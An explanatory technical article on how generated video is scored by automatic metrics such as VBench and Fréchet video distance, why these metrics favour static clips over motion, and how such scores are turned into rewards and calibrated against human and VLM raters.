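# Calibrating rewards for generated video: when automatic metrics disagree with human and model raters

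## How a generated video is scored and how the score becomes a reward

A text-to-video generator is a machine-learning model that turns a written prompt into a short clip. Developers who compare such generators, or try to improve one, have to judge thousands of clips, and paying people to watch them all costs too much. They therefore do most of the scoring with automatic metrics, which are fixed programs or pretrained networks that compute a number from a video. Raters, who give opinions of clips, can be people or VLM judges. A VLM judge is a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images or video) instructed to score a clip or choose between two.

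Metrics and raters often disagree, most plainly when a video is frozen. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gradually removed motion from the output of eight video-editing models. One version showed every second frame twice, another showed every fourth frame four times, and the last repeated the first frame throughout. A standard metric of frame similarity rose at each step, from 0.869 for the originals to 0.919, 0.950 and a perfect 1.000. In a separate test, 25 viewers preferred the originals to the first version in 96% of votes and to the second in 98%. The test did not include fully frozen clips, but a VLM judge gave those the lowest average score, 3.71 out of 7, against 5.29 for the originals.

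Picking clips by that metric alone would yield stills. A common remedy is to use a composite reward, which is a weighted sum of several metrics, so that movement, for example, counts as well as consistency. A composite reward whose weights have been fitted to agree with raters is a calibrated reward.

### From noise to a clip

Most current generators are latent diffusion models. The survey *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts. An encoder compresses a video into a much smaller array of numbers, called its latent. A transformer, the type of network also used in language models, cleans up noisy latents. Developers train it by adding random noise to the latents of real videos and having it remove the noise, with the caption as a guide. A decoder turns the clean latent back into pixels.

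To make a new clip, the program starts from pure noise. The network removes the noise gradually, often over about 50 steps, while the prompt guides the result. The decoder then produces the frames. Different starting noise gives a different clip for the same prompt, so it can help to generate several and keep one.

The network's estimate of the noise also implies an estimate of the finished clip. Write $z_t$ for the latent with $t$ steps to go, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$ for the noise that the network predicts in it, and $\alpha_t$ for a number between 0 and 1 that grows as the noise shrinks. Then

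$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

is a one-step guess at the clean latent. The guess is poor early on and improves towards the end. It allows a program to score a clip that does not exist yet.

This kind of training teaches a generator to imitate its data, without accounting for what viewers like. According to the survey, pretrained generators often produce static scenes or very small movements, because limited motion lowers the risk of visible errors. They therefore already tend to make the kind of clip that a consistency metric overrates.

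### Six metrics and what they leave out

The metrics that developers most often combine come from *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023), a test suite that splits video quality into sixteen scores. *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search* (Oshima, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) uses six of them as components of a reward. The formulas below give the score of a single clip with $T$ frames.

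Subject consistency measures whether the main subject keeps its appearance. DINO, an image network that learned from unlabelled pictures, converts frame $t$ into a list of numbers $d_t$, scaled to length one. The product $\langle d_s, d_t\rangle$ is the cosine similarity of two frames and equals 1 when their features coincide. The metric compares each frame with the opening frame and with the one just before it:

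$$R_{\text{subject}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{1}{2}\Big(\langle d_1,d_t\rangle+\langle d_{t-1},d_t\rangle\Big)$$

A frozen clip scores 1, because every product is 1 and the formula has no term for movement. The formula can distinguish a dog that melts into a different dog from a dog that turns around only to the extent that DINO's features happen to change less when the dog turns.

Motion smoothness tests whether movement is predictable over very short spans. The program deletes every odd-numbered frame and has an interpolation network re-create it from its neighbours. It then takes the mean absolute error (MAE) between the re-created pixels and the original ones. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, hence

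$$R_{\text{smooth}} = \frac{255-\text{MAE}}{255}$$

A still picture is easy to interpolate, so it scores close to the maximum. Playing a clip backwards should barely change its score, because each missing frame still lies between the same two neighbours, yet Oshima and colleagues list reverse playback among the common faults of generated video. Scores also fall within a narrow range. Huang and colleagues found that clips of random noise could score as low as about 0.71, while the four generators they tested all averaged between 0.92 and 0.97.

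Dynamic degree measures how much a clip moves. It relies on optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel travels from one frame to the next. With $v_t$ for the flow between frames $t$ and $t+1$, Oshima and colleagues add up the flow's size and compress the total:

$$R_{\text{dynamic}} = \frac{1}{16}\log\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert v_t\rVert$$

The division by 16 brings the result into roughly the same range as the other metrics. Huang and colleagues' original version instead averages the largest 5% of flows in a clip, uses that average to decide whether the clip is static, and reports the share of a generator's clips that are not. A VBench "dynamic degree of 45%" therefore means that 45% of the clips were classified as non-static, and it gives little information about how much motion any one clip contains. Both versions measure only the amount of motion, so a shaking camera or an arm that bends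 the wrong way at speed adds flow just as a galloping horse does.

Aesthetic quality and imaging quality look at frames one by one. For aesthetics, a small predictor from the LAION project, which works on features from the image-text network CLIP, gives each frame a rating $a_t$ from 0 to 10 for composition, colour and artistic merit. For imaging quality, a network called MUSIQ, which learned from ratings of smartphone photographs, gives each frame a mark $q_t$ out of 100 that falls with blur, noise and over-exposure. The clip's scores are plain averages:

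$$R_{\text{aesthetic}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{a_t}{10},\qquad R_{\text{imaging}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{q_t}{100}$$

Shuffle the frames at random and neither number changes. Fast action can even cost a clip points, because rapid movement blurs individual frames.

Text-video consistency is the only one of the six that takes the prompt into account. ViCLIP, a network trained on ten million pairs of videos and texts, turns eight frames from the clip into one vector and the prompt into another, and the score is their cosine similarity:

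$$R_{\text{text}}=\langle v^{\text{video}},v^{\text{text}}\rangle$$

Anything that happens between the eight sampled frames doesn't affect the score. Absolute scores are low even for good matches. In Huang and colleagues' tests, real stock footage averaged 0.34 against its own captions, and the best generator reached 0.26.

A composite reward $r^*$ combines metrics $r_i$ with weights $w_i$, usually as an average:

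$$r^*=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights on the metrics can determine which clip scores higher overall. Suppose a lively clip scores 0.95 for consistency and 0.60 for dynamic degree, and a stiller one scores 0.99 and 0.50. With equal weights, the lively clip scores higher, at 0.775 to 0.745. If dynamic degree has a quarter of the weight of consistency, the stiller clip scores higher, at 0.892 to 0.880. Such conflicts are common, as Oshima and colleagues found that dynamic degree tends to correlate negatively with many of the other metrics.

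Even when metrics are weighted equally, one that barely varies from clip to clip has little effect on the ranking. In *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (2026), a paper on steering image-to-video generation, the share of clips with noticeable motion rose from 23.0% to 44.9% as the method selected better clips, while five other VBench-style metrics stayed tightly clustered. The paper attributes this to those five metrics being insensitive to subtle improvements that people notice. That is plausible, but the scores would also stay flat if the clips had improved in ways those metrics were not designed to measure.

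### Raters, and how to measure agreement with them

People are the audience for video, so their judgement is the usual standard. VLM judges stand in for them because they are cheaper. Oshima and colleagues gave their judge the prompt and the clip and asked for some reasoning, then a single score from 1 to 10 based on visual quality, whether the amount of motion suits the prompt, smoothness and naturalness, and the match with the text. Developers can also train a network, called a reward model, on raters' past judgements to predict new ones, but it also learns its raters' errors.

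Raters can score each clip or compare two clips. Scores are easy to average, but one rater's 7 may be another's 5. Comparing clips avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues' annotators watched two clips for the same prompt and answered "A is better", "B is better" or "same quality", judging one aspect at a time.

Pairwise comparisons need a rule for ties. Huang and colleagues give each side half a win, as does *HumanScore* (2026), a benchmark of human movement in generated video. The choice of rule slightly changes the reported agreement. In *WorldMark* (2026), a benchmark for interactive video, metrics matched 85.1% of the preferences that people expressed, or 87.0% if every tie counted as agreement. Metrics almost never produce ties, because their scores have many decimal places. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) therefore counts two clips as equal if their scores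 differ by less than a threshold.

Three statistics do most of the work of expressing agreement, and a small example from Huang and colleagues' data shows how they differ. A generator's win ratio is its points (one for a win, half for a tie) divided by the number of comparisons it took part in. For subject consistency, the four generators had these win ratios:

| Generator | According to the metric | According to people |
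|---|---|---|
| LaVie | 67.87% | 69.95% |
| CogVideo | 58.33% | 53.33% |
| ModelScope | 49.07% | 56.30% |
| VideoCrafter | 24.72% | 20.42% |

Pearson correlation measures how close the points $(x_i, y_i)$ lie to a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}\sqrt{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and here it is 0.965. Spearman correlation discards the distances and keeps the ranks. With $n$ items, no ties, and $\delta_i$ for the difference between an item's two ranks,

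$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The metric's ranking differs from the human ranking only in the order of CogVideo and ModelScope, so $\sum_i\delta_i^2=2$ and $\rho=0.8$. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the score favors the one the rater preferred; random guessing would get 50%. It is usually computed on pairs of videos, but it also works on pairs of generators. Here the metric agrees with people on five of the six pairs, or 83%.

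The same data set therefore gives 0.965, 0.8 or 83%, depending on the measure of agreement. The Pearson correlation is the highest because VideoCrafter is far behind the other generators in both the automatic scores and the human judgments, and it alone contributes about two thirds of the correlation's numerator. (Huang and colleagues' caption refers to Spearman's coefficient, but the 96.51% in their table is the Pearson value.) Pearson correlation can be low when ratings bunch together. *AVGen-Bench* (2026), which tests generators of video with sound, reports a Pearson correlation of only 0.55 for musical pitch and attributes this mainly to the generators, which were so bad at pitch that nearly all the human ratings were at the bottom of the scale, where small errors outweigh the differences between ratings.

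*From Scores to Samples* (2026) tested how closely a VLM judge, used in place of human raters, matches their preferences. For each of 20 prompts, the judge compared two clips using 24 frames from each. The margins it reported correlated at 0.595 with the average preference of 42 people. The correlation is statistically clear, but it accounts for only about a third of the variation in what people preferred, and 20 pairs is a small sample.

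### Agreement about clips and agreement about models

A metric can rank generators correctly and still be useless for choosing between two clips from the same generator. Take two generators with two clips each:

| Clip | Metric | Rater |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A, clip 1 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Generator A, clip 2 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Generator B, clip 1 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Generator B, clip 2 | 0.6 | 5 |

Generator A has a higher average than generator B on both measures, so the two measures rank the generators the same way. Across all four clips, the Pearson correlation is 0.50 and the metric orders four of the six pairs correctly. But within each generator, the metric scores the worse clip higher.

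*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), a paper on text generation, sets out formulas that carry over to video. Let $X_{ij}$ be the metric's score for the output of model $j$ on prompt $i$, $Y_{ij}$ the rater's score, and $C$ any correlation. Then

$$r_{\text{sample}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}C(X_i,Y_i),\qquad r_{\text{system}}=C(\bar X,\bar Y)$$

The sample-level figure compares outputs for one prompt at a time and averages the correlations. The system-level figure averages each model's scores over all prompts, then computes a single correlation. Averaging cancels the noise in single clips, so the system-level figure is usually higher. *MSBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-shot videos, finds higher agreement with people for whole systems than for single videos on most of its measures. Its physical plausibility score is the least reliable for single videos but still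 separates the systems well. *HumanScore* reports Spearman correlations near 1.0, but only for ranking models. In *VideoArgus* (2026), existing text-to-video evaluators agreed only weakly with people on how to rank different generators' clips for the same prompt.

Model-level figures also rest on very few data points. With three models, Spearman's coefficient can take only four values: 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. *CultureScore* (2026), which evaluates whether generated videos depict cultures faithfully, found −0.5 for VideoScore, a widely used reward model, because VideoScore gave its highest score to the generator that annotators ranked last. This reversal is notable, but three models are too few to judge VideoScore in general.

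Rewards are mostly used to compare clips that one generator made for the same prompt. A metric's high correlation on a leaderboard is weak evidence that it can make these comparisons well.

### From reporting to fine-tuning

A score becomes a reward when someone changes the output to raise it. Developers want to maximise the probability that a viewer finds clip $x$ good for prompt $c$. They can't compute that probability, so they maximise a computable score $r(x,c)$ instead and assume that the probability rises with it. Oshima and colleagues write this assumption as the probability being proportional to $\exp(r(x,c)/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is a constant. Where the assumption fails, the reward can rise while quality stays the same or falls, which is known as reward hacking. The damage a flawed score does depends on how strongly the method optimises it.

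Reporting a score puts the least optimization pressure on the clips. The developer publishes the score and the clips stay the same, although a team that releases whichever version scores best is already selecting on it. Best-of-N applies a little more pressure because the program generates N clips for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Even with N = 64, the reward doesn't affect how the clips are generated, so a frozen clip can win only if the generator happens to produce one among the 64.

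Search during generation uses the score earlier, at each denoising step. The program creates several slightly different latents, predicts the finished clip from each in one step, scores the predictions, and continues from the best. Greedy search keeps one latent, while beam search, which Oshima and colleagues adapted to video, keeps several so that one misleading early score does less harm. With eight candidates at each of 50 steps, a clip needs about 400 evaluations, compared with eight for best-of-8. Calling a commercial VLM that many times is impractical, so a weighted sum of metrics that need little compute becomes attractive.

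If the reward is differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how a small change in the pixels would change the score, a developer can adjust the starting noise of a single clip to raise the reward. This may produce a clip that random sampling would almost never have produced.

Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights, which affects every clip it makes afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces clips, a reward function scores them, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This works with any score, including one from a VLM judge. Reward-gradient methods backpropagate the score's gradient through the decoder to the generator's weights. This gives a more direct training signal but requires a differentiable reward and, for video, a lot of memory.

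Li and colleagues tried several of these methods with one composite reward that combined terms for following the instruction, preserving the source video and staying consistent over time. Optimising the noise cut motion by 55%, in a set-up where the appearance terms were held back so that only the consistency term could drive the change. Reward-gradient fine-tuning cut motion by 28% across all clips and by 61% among clips that started with real movement, even though the measured match with the text improved. Best-of-N caused no comparable loss among the candidates they sampled. On a different generator, CogVideoX-2b, fine-tuning against the same reward increased motion by 19%, so the outcome depends on the generator as well as the reward.

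## Metrics that overlook motion: Fréchet video distance and VBench

Fréchet video distance (FVD) is one of the metrics researchers use most often to compare video generators. It measures how far a set of generated clips is from a set of real ones. It needs a whole set, so researchers can't use it to choose between two clips for the same prompt. But research teams use it to choose network designs and settings, so its biases can end up in the generators that others later tune. VBench, the source of the six metrics above, scores single clips, and its public leaderboard adds the scores into one total. A generator can score well on either measure even if the motion in its clips is poor or almost absent.

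### What FVD computes

To compute FVD, a program passes every clip through a pretrained network, which turns it into a list of numbers called features. It then fits a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, to the features of the real clips and another to those of the generated clips. Each Gaussian has a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$, a table of how much the features vary and how they vary together. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated,

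$$\text{FVD}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a table. Lower is better. If there were only one feature, with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_g$, the formula would shrink to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$. A generator therefore scores well when its clips resemble real ones on average and are about as varied.

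Fréchet video distance measures resemblance between features, which usually come from I3D, a network trained to name the human action in a clip. Its training set, Kinetics-400, sorts clips into 400 kinds of action. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) explain why this training favours the look of frames over motion. Only one of the 400 classes contains a saxophone, so a network can recognise "playing saxophone" from the instrument alone, and its features need not record what the musician's hands are doing. Earlier researchers had found that networks could classify such clips decently without modelling time. Most Kinetics clips also centre on people, so the features may be unreliable for other footage, such as time-lapses of clouds.

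### How little flicker costs

To test the suspicion, Ge and colleagues damaged real clips in two ways that made the frames equally bad but the motion different. In the steady version, every frame of a clip got the same blur or the same local warping. In the flickering version, each frame got a new blur or warp, so the picture jittered. They confirmed with a frame-by-frame distance that the frames had deteriorated equally. For blur, this distance differed by at most 1.1% between the two versions on all six data sets. Any further rise in FVD must come from the flicker.

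The table gives that rise, first with the usual I3D features and then with features from VideoMAE-v2, a network trained to fill in hidden patches of unlabelled video. This copy was trained further on Something-Something v2, a set of clips of people doing simple things with everyday objects, in which movement distinguishes the classes more than scenery does.

| Source of the clips | I3D, blur | I3D, warping | VideoMAE-v2, blur | VideoMAE-v2, warping |
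|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 (human actions) | +17% | +73% | +213% | +435% |
| Sky Time-lapse | +36% | +123% | +473% | +641% |
| FaceForensics (talking heads) | +4% | +51% | +259% | +488% |
| Taichi-HD | +18% | +82% | +218% | +808% |
| Something-Something v2 | +14% | +57% | +246% | +252% |
| Kinetics-400 | +16% | +76% | +206% | +351% |

With I3D, warping that changes from frame to frame raises the distance considerably, but blurred talking heads score almost the same whether or not they jitter. The percentages alone can't show that either network is right, since nobody knows how much flicker should raise the distance. A reversed ranking is stronger evidence. Ge and colleagues warped one set of clips steadily and got an FVD of 317.10. They warped another set differently in each frame, which made it flicker visibly, and got 310.52, a better score. The flickering set had slightly milder damage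 in each frame, and this outweighed the jitter in the score. Ge and colleagues consider it evident that most people would choose the steady set.

VideoMAE-v2 differs from I3D in size, design and training data, so Ge and colleagues also compared two networks of similar size that were both trained on Kinetics-400, the first to name actions and the second to fill in hidden patches. In blurred videos, flicker raised the distance computed with the first network by 0.5% to 10%, and with the second by 54% to 221%. They conclude that the training task matters most. A network needs to represent how things move to reconstruct missing pieces of video, but often not to name an action.

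The bias also showed up in generators that other researchers had built. One version of StyleGAN-V, an older generator trained on skies, produced clouds that fell into repeating patterns over 128 frames. It still scored better than the normal version on I3D-based FVD, where lower is better (172.71 against 190.82). With the VideoMAE-v2 features, it scored worse (616.74 against 332.80).

Selecting clips by FVD can even offset a complete lack of movement. Ge and colleagues took 16,384 clips from each of several generators, froze each clip on its first frame, and searched for the 2,048 frozen clips that gave the lowest FVD. Freezing raised FVD substantially for every generator, so the metric is sensitive to missing motion, but selection then cut it by 32% to 55%. For one generator of sky videos, FVD was 157 for moving clips, 231 for frozen clips, and 116 for the selected frozen clips. For the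 other kinds of footage, the selected frozen clips still had a higher FVD than ordinary moving clips. When FVD was computed with VideoMAE-v2 features, selection reduced it by at most 13%.

### Splitting the distance into appearance and flicker

Two years later, Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, found a way to see which features a given distance comes from. The Fréchet distance is also the lowest possible average cost of moving the real Gaussian onto the generated one, where the cost of moving a point is the square of how far it travels. If $T(x)$ is the place where the cheapest plan puts point $x$, the part of the distance that lies along a direction $w$ in feature space is

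$$\text{FD}(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top(x-T(x)))^2\big]$$

Added up over a full set of perpendicular directions, these parts give back the whole distance.

They rebuilt the steady and flickering sets from 2,048 clips of human actions. The ten directions in which the steady set departs most from real video served as appearance directions. The ten in which the flickering set departs most from the steady one served as flicker directions. Then they measured how much of a set's total distance from real video lay along each group. They did this for the flickering clips and also for clips from ModelScope, a real text-to-video generator. These are the results with the directions found from blur:

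| Clips | Features | Appearance directions | Flicker directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickering set | I3D | 66% | 27% |
| Flickering set | VideoMAE-v2 | 18% | 61% |
| ModelScope | I3D | 29% | 15% |
| ModelScope | VideoMAE-v2 | 10% | 10% |

(The two groups overlap, so the shares in a row need not add up to a fixed total.) The result explains the earlier finding well for the damaged clips, because under I3D most of the distance comes from the blur that both sets share, and the added flicker hardly changes it. It explains less for the real generator, ModelScope. The balance shifts towards flicker as expected, but each group accounts for less than a third of the distance, so blur and jitter of this kind are only part of what separates ModelScope's clips from real footage.

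### What the VBench validation covered

Huang and colleagues built VBench partly because FVD and similar metrics did not match human judgements. They also objected to reducing quality to a single number, since one viewer may mind flicker most and another may care more about fidelity to the prompt. VBench therefore scores sixteen dimensions separately, each with its own prompts and its own test against human judgement.

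VBench's validation used four generators, each of which made five clips per prompt, and annotators compared all six pairs of generators in each of the five rounds. With about 100 prompts per dimension, that makes roughly 3,000 comparisons per dimension. The validation reduces these to one win ratio per generator and correlates the four ratios with the metric's own win ratios. The correlations were high, which supports using VBench to rank generators on one dimension at a time, but they don't show whether the metric picks the better of two clips from the same generator.

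The annotators judged one aspect at a time, so when they compared clips on subject consistency, they were right to prefer a clip whose subject stayed consistent because it didn't move. Each metric can therefore match human judgments of the aspect it measures, while the sum of the metrics ranks clips differently from how a viewer would rank them overall.

Two audits from 2026 test VBench on newer models. *WorldJen* (2026), which proposes a rival benchmark, tested six generators on VBench and found scores so close to the maximum that the models differed by less than three percentage points on most dimensions. VBench's quality ranking put 11 of 15 pairs of generators in the right order, a Spearman correlation of 0.60. With only six models, that correlation could come from chance or from a fairly good metric, so the narrow spread of scores near the maximum is the more useful result.

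The other audit, *CodingVBench* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), looked at single clips. Three annotators judged whether videos for 120 VBench prompts showed everything the prompt requested. A third of the videos came from the generator MiniMax-H3, and coding models made the rest by writing animation programs. On MiniMax-H3's clips, VBench's checks for actions, objects, colours and positions accepted 86% of those that people passed and 75% of those that people failed, so they were little help in choosing among these clips. The checks agreed with people 70.0% of the time, whereas accepting every clip would have agreed 73.3% of the time. Across all the videos, the checks agreed with people 71.6% of the time, compared with 88.6% for accepting everything. These rates don't carry over to VBench as a whole, because Zhu and colleagues picked half of the prompts on the basis that VBench had accepted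 only one of two videos for them.

One error resembles the saxophone problem: for "baby waking up", MiniMax-H3 produced a baby that stayed asleep, and VBench gave it full marks for the action. VBench scores actions with a classifier built around the same Kinetics-400 classes, and a baby in bed presumably looks enough like the right class. Zhu and colleagues also edited 50 animations so that they no longer matched the prompt, for instance by freezing the actor or playing the event backwards. VBench's checks often gave the edited video the same score as the original. A VLM judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was given eight frames of each video and scored all 50 edits lower than the originals. On MiniMax-H3's clips, however, it accepted 37.5% of the failures. The audit didn't cover VBench's smoothness and consistency scores.

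### How the total score weights motion

The VBench paper gives no total, but the leaderboard does. AISBench, a separate testing tool that follows the official scoring script, documents the steps. The script first stretches each raw score to run from 0 to 1 between a fixed minimum and maximum:

$$s=\frac{\text{raw}-\text{min}}{\text{max}-\text{min}}$$

It then takes two weighted averages, one over the dimensions of video quality and one over the dimensions that concern the prompt. Dynamic degree has a weight of 0.5 and every other dimension a weight of 1. Finally, quality counts four times as much as the match with the prompt:

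$$\text{total}=\frac{4\times\text{quality}+\text{semantic}}{5}$$

VBench's quality score has seven dimensions. Four measure steadiness (subject consistency, background consistency, temporal flickering and motion smoothness), two assess single frames, and one is dynamic degree. Background consistency compares CLIP features between frames, and temporal flickering compares the pixels of neighbouring frames in scenes that should be still. Dynamic degree supplies 7.7% of the quality score and 6.2% of the total, while the four steadiness dimensions supply 62% and 49%.

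The stretching also matters. Motion smoothness has a minimum of 70.60 and a maximum of 99.75, so one raw point of smoothness becomes 3.4 points after stretching, while one raw point of dynamic degree stays one point and then counts half. Two of the generators in Huang and colleagues' tests illustrate the effect:

| Dimension | LaVie | VideoCrafter | LaVie's lead after stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
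| Subject consistency | 91.41 | 86.24 | 6.1 |
| Background consistency | 97.47 | 92.88 | 6.2 |
| Temporal flickering | 98.30 | 97.60 | 1.9 |
| Motion smoothness | 96.38 | 91.79 | 15.7 |
| Dynamic degree | 49.72 | 89.72 | −40.0 |

LaVie's four leads add up to 29.9 points. VideoCrafter leads by 40 points in dynamic degree, but at half weight this counts for only 20, so LaVie comes out ahead on these five dimensions. VideoCrafter would come out ahead with any weight above 0.75. Annotators also found VideoCrafter the least consistent of the four generators, so LaVie may well deserve the higher rank. But the weight of 0.5 determines the ranking here, and neither the paper nor AISBench derives it from anyone's judgement of whole videos.

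Huang and colleagues noticed this conflict. They included dynamic degree because relatively static scenes can "cheat" their way to high consistency. In their results, the four generators' ranking by dynamic degree is the exact reverse of their ranking on both subject consistency and motion smoothness.

### Quality scores fall as motion rises

With four generators, that pattern could be a coincidence. *Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2024) examined it clip by clip with a testing protocol called DEVIL. DEVIL uses about 800 prompts, spread evenly over five grades of expected motion, from a posed portrait to an erupting volcano. Earlier prompt sets, including VBench's, leaned heavily towards calm scenes. Oshima and colleagues later used DEVIL's prompts to fit their weights.

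DEVIL measures motion with seven scores over three spans of time. It compares neighbouring frames using optical flow, structural difference, and the distance between compact fingerprints of the frames. It compares longer segments using two measures of how little the content repeats. It scores the whole clip by the amount of data a video compressor needs beyond the first frame and by the spread of the frames' DINO features. Six people rated clips for motion at each span, and a linear regression fitted the scores for each span to their ratings. The overall motion score is the average of the three fitted scores.

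This is a small case of calibration, although the target is how much a clip moves rather than how good it looks. On the quarter of the clips held back for testing, the fitted scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.96 to 0.98. Most of that agreement existed before fitting. For motion between neighbouring frames, for example, the best single score reached a correlation of 0.964 and the fitted combination reached 0.965.

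The team ran ten generators and, for six of them, correlated the motion score with other scores across each generator's own clips. The ranges below cover the six generators (GEN-2, Pika, VideoCrafter2, Open-Sora, StreamingT2V and FreeNoise-Lavie):

| Score | Correlation with motion |
|---|---|
| Subject consistency | −0.87 to −0.91 |
| Background consistency | −0.73 to −0.86 |
| Motion smoothness | −0.54 to −0.75 |
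| Naturalness | −0.36 to −0.50 |
| Aesthetic score | −0.15 to −0.40 |

The top figure is partly a result of how the scores are built. One of DEVIL's seven motion scores measures how much DINO features vary over a clip, and subject consistency measures how similar they stay, so when one rises the other almost has to fall. Naturalness is more informative because it shares no components with the motion score. A VLM judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, graded each clip on five levels from completely fictitious to almost real, checking for faults such as a cat with an extra leg. Its grades correlated at 0.79 with people's. They also fell as motion rose, though less closely than subject consistency did, so clips with more motion probably do contain more faults. The consistency metrics track motion more closely than these grades do, probably in part because they penalize movement itself. However, the clips came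 from different prompts, and a volcano is harder to generate than a portrait even when it barely moves, so differences in subject may explain some of the link between motion and faults.

As a correction, *Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models* proposes averaging quality over levels of motion instead of over clips. The program divides the range of motion scores into 12 equal intervals, averages naturalness, smoothness and the two consistency scores within each interval to get $C_l$, and then averages the intervals:

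$$D_{\text{quality}}=\frac{1}{12}\sum_{l=1}^{12}C_l$$

A thousand nearly still clips now count no more than a handful with a lot of motion, and a generator that never produces fast motion gets no credit for the high-motion intervals.

| Generator | Low motion | Medium | High | All 12 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-2 | 93.4 | 45.4 | 0.0 | 46.3 |
| Pika | 90.0 | 66.4 | 0.0 | 52.1 |
| Open-Sora | 84.4 | 84.5 | 22.2 | 63.7 |
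| FreeNoise-Lavie | 65.9 | 87.7 | 45.5 | 66.3 |

(The paper prints 43.6 for GEN-2 overall, which is VideoCrafter2's figure; GEN-2's three parts average 46.3.)

GEN-2, the best of the ten at low motion, drops to eighth overall. The correction removes the advantage of static video, but mostly by counting empty intervals as zero. GEN-2's smoothness falls from 99.5 at low motion to 49.7 at medium motion, almost exactly half, as one would expect if it filled two of the four medium intervals with equally smooth clips. The clips GEN-2 did produce were probably smoother than FreeNoise-Lavie's.

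A generator can also raise its corrected score by adding motion the prompt doesn't call for. DEVIL measures this separately, as the share of prompt pairs in which the prompt that calls for more motion gets the clip with more motion. GEN-2 scored 82.5% and FreeNoise-Lavie 58.7%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The correction also scores a generator's whole output rather than single clips, so a developer can't use it directly for best-of-N selection or as a training reward.

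### Motion lost in training

The same conflict appears in scores from a trained reward model. In *McSc*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one on about 121,000 human-annotated videos and found a strong negative correlation between its scores for motion and visual quality. The human labels it learned from may also favor clips with little movement.

They also recorded VBench scores for VideoCrafter2, a later version of the generator above, before and after VideoDPO, a method that trains a generator on pairs of its clips, using automatic scores to choose which clip is preferred and which is rejected. Dynamic degree fell from 42.50 to 32.64, while the VBench total rose from 80.44 to 81.93. Under the leaderboard's weights, the ten-point drop in dynamic degree lowers the total by only about 0.6 points, and gains elsewhere more than offset it. Smoothness and subject consistency also fell,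 so the increase didn't come from steadier clips. Part of it came from a better match with the prompt, whose score rose from 73.43 to 77.38.

Yang and colleagues changed the training so that a preferred clip counted for less if it had less motion than the rejected one. That version reached a dynamic degree of 43.26 and a total score of 83.97. In this case, at least, a higher score did not require losing motion.

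### Why fewer errors can mean less movement

FVD and VBench work very differently, but a generator can score better on both by producing less motion, for a similar reason. To animate a running dog, a generator has to invent legs in new positions, fur seen from new angles and ground that the dog had hidden. It can smear or distort any of these, and keeping the dog nearly still avoids most of that risk. FVD with I3D features worsens when frames are smeared but improves little when the running motion is right. VBench's consistency scores fall because of the distortions and also because the dog changes pose. Unlike those scores, FVD penalises a set of fully frozen videos, unless the stills are carefully selected.

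A crude model shows what this means for a composite reward. Let $m$ be the amount of motion in a clip, and suppose that a metric of consistency starts at 1 and loses $k$ for each unit of motion, through real errors and mistaken ones together. Give consistency the weight $w_c$ and motion the weight $w_d$. The reward is then

$$r=w_c(1-km)+w_d m=w_c+(w_d-kw_c)\,m$$

If $w_d$ is smaller than $kw_c$, a still clip scores highest. If it is larger, the clip with the most motion scores highest, whatever the prompt. Real metrics don't fall linearly, so the optimum can lie between these extremes, depending on the ratio of the weights and how error-prone the generator is. A weight that suits one generator may lead another to produce still clips. A developer can't determine the right ratio from the metrics alone, so has to guess it or fit it to raters' judgements.

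## Weights fitted to human ratings: EvalCrafter and VisionReward

The most direct way to fit weights is to have people score a sample of clips and then find the weights that best reproduce their scores. *EvalCrafter* (Liu, Cun and colleagues, 2023) did this for automatic metrics, using linear regression, to build a leaderboard of text-to-video generators. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the metrics with yes-or-no questions and the scores with choices between two clips. In both projects the raters did not favor clips with more movement, and the fitted weights reflect that.

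### EvalCrafter: a regression for each aspect

EvalCrafter has 17 metrics, sorted into four aspects of quality:

| Aspect | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Visual quality | Aesthetic and technical scores from a network trained on viewers' ratings; inception score, which rises with the variety of content |
| Match with the prompt | CLIP similarity between frames and prompt; similarity to still images made from the same prompt; word overlap between the prompt and automatic captions; presence, number and colour of objects; likeness of celebrities; correctness of written text |
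| Motion quality | Whether a classifier recognises the requested action; average optical flow; whether the amount of flow suits the prompt |
| Temporal consistency | Warping error; CLIP similarity of neighbouring frames; similarity of faces to the first frame |

A program computes warping error by shifting the pixels of one frame along the optical flow and measuring how much the result differs from the actual next frame.

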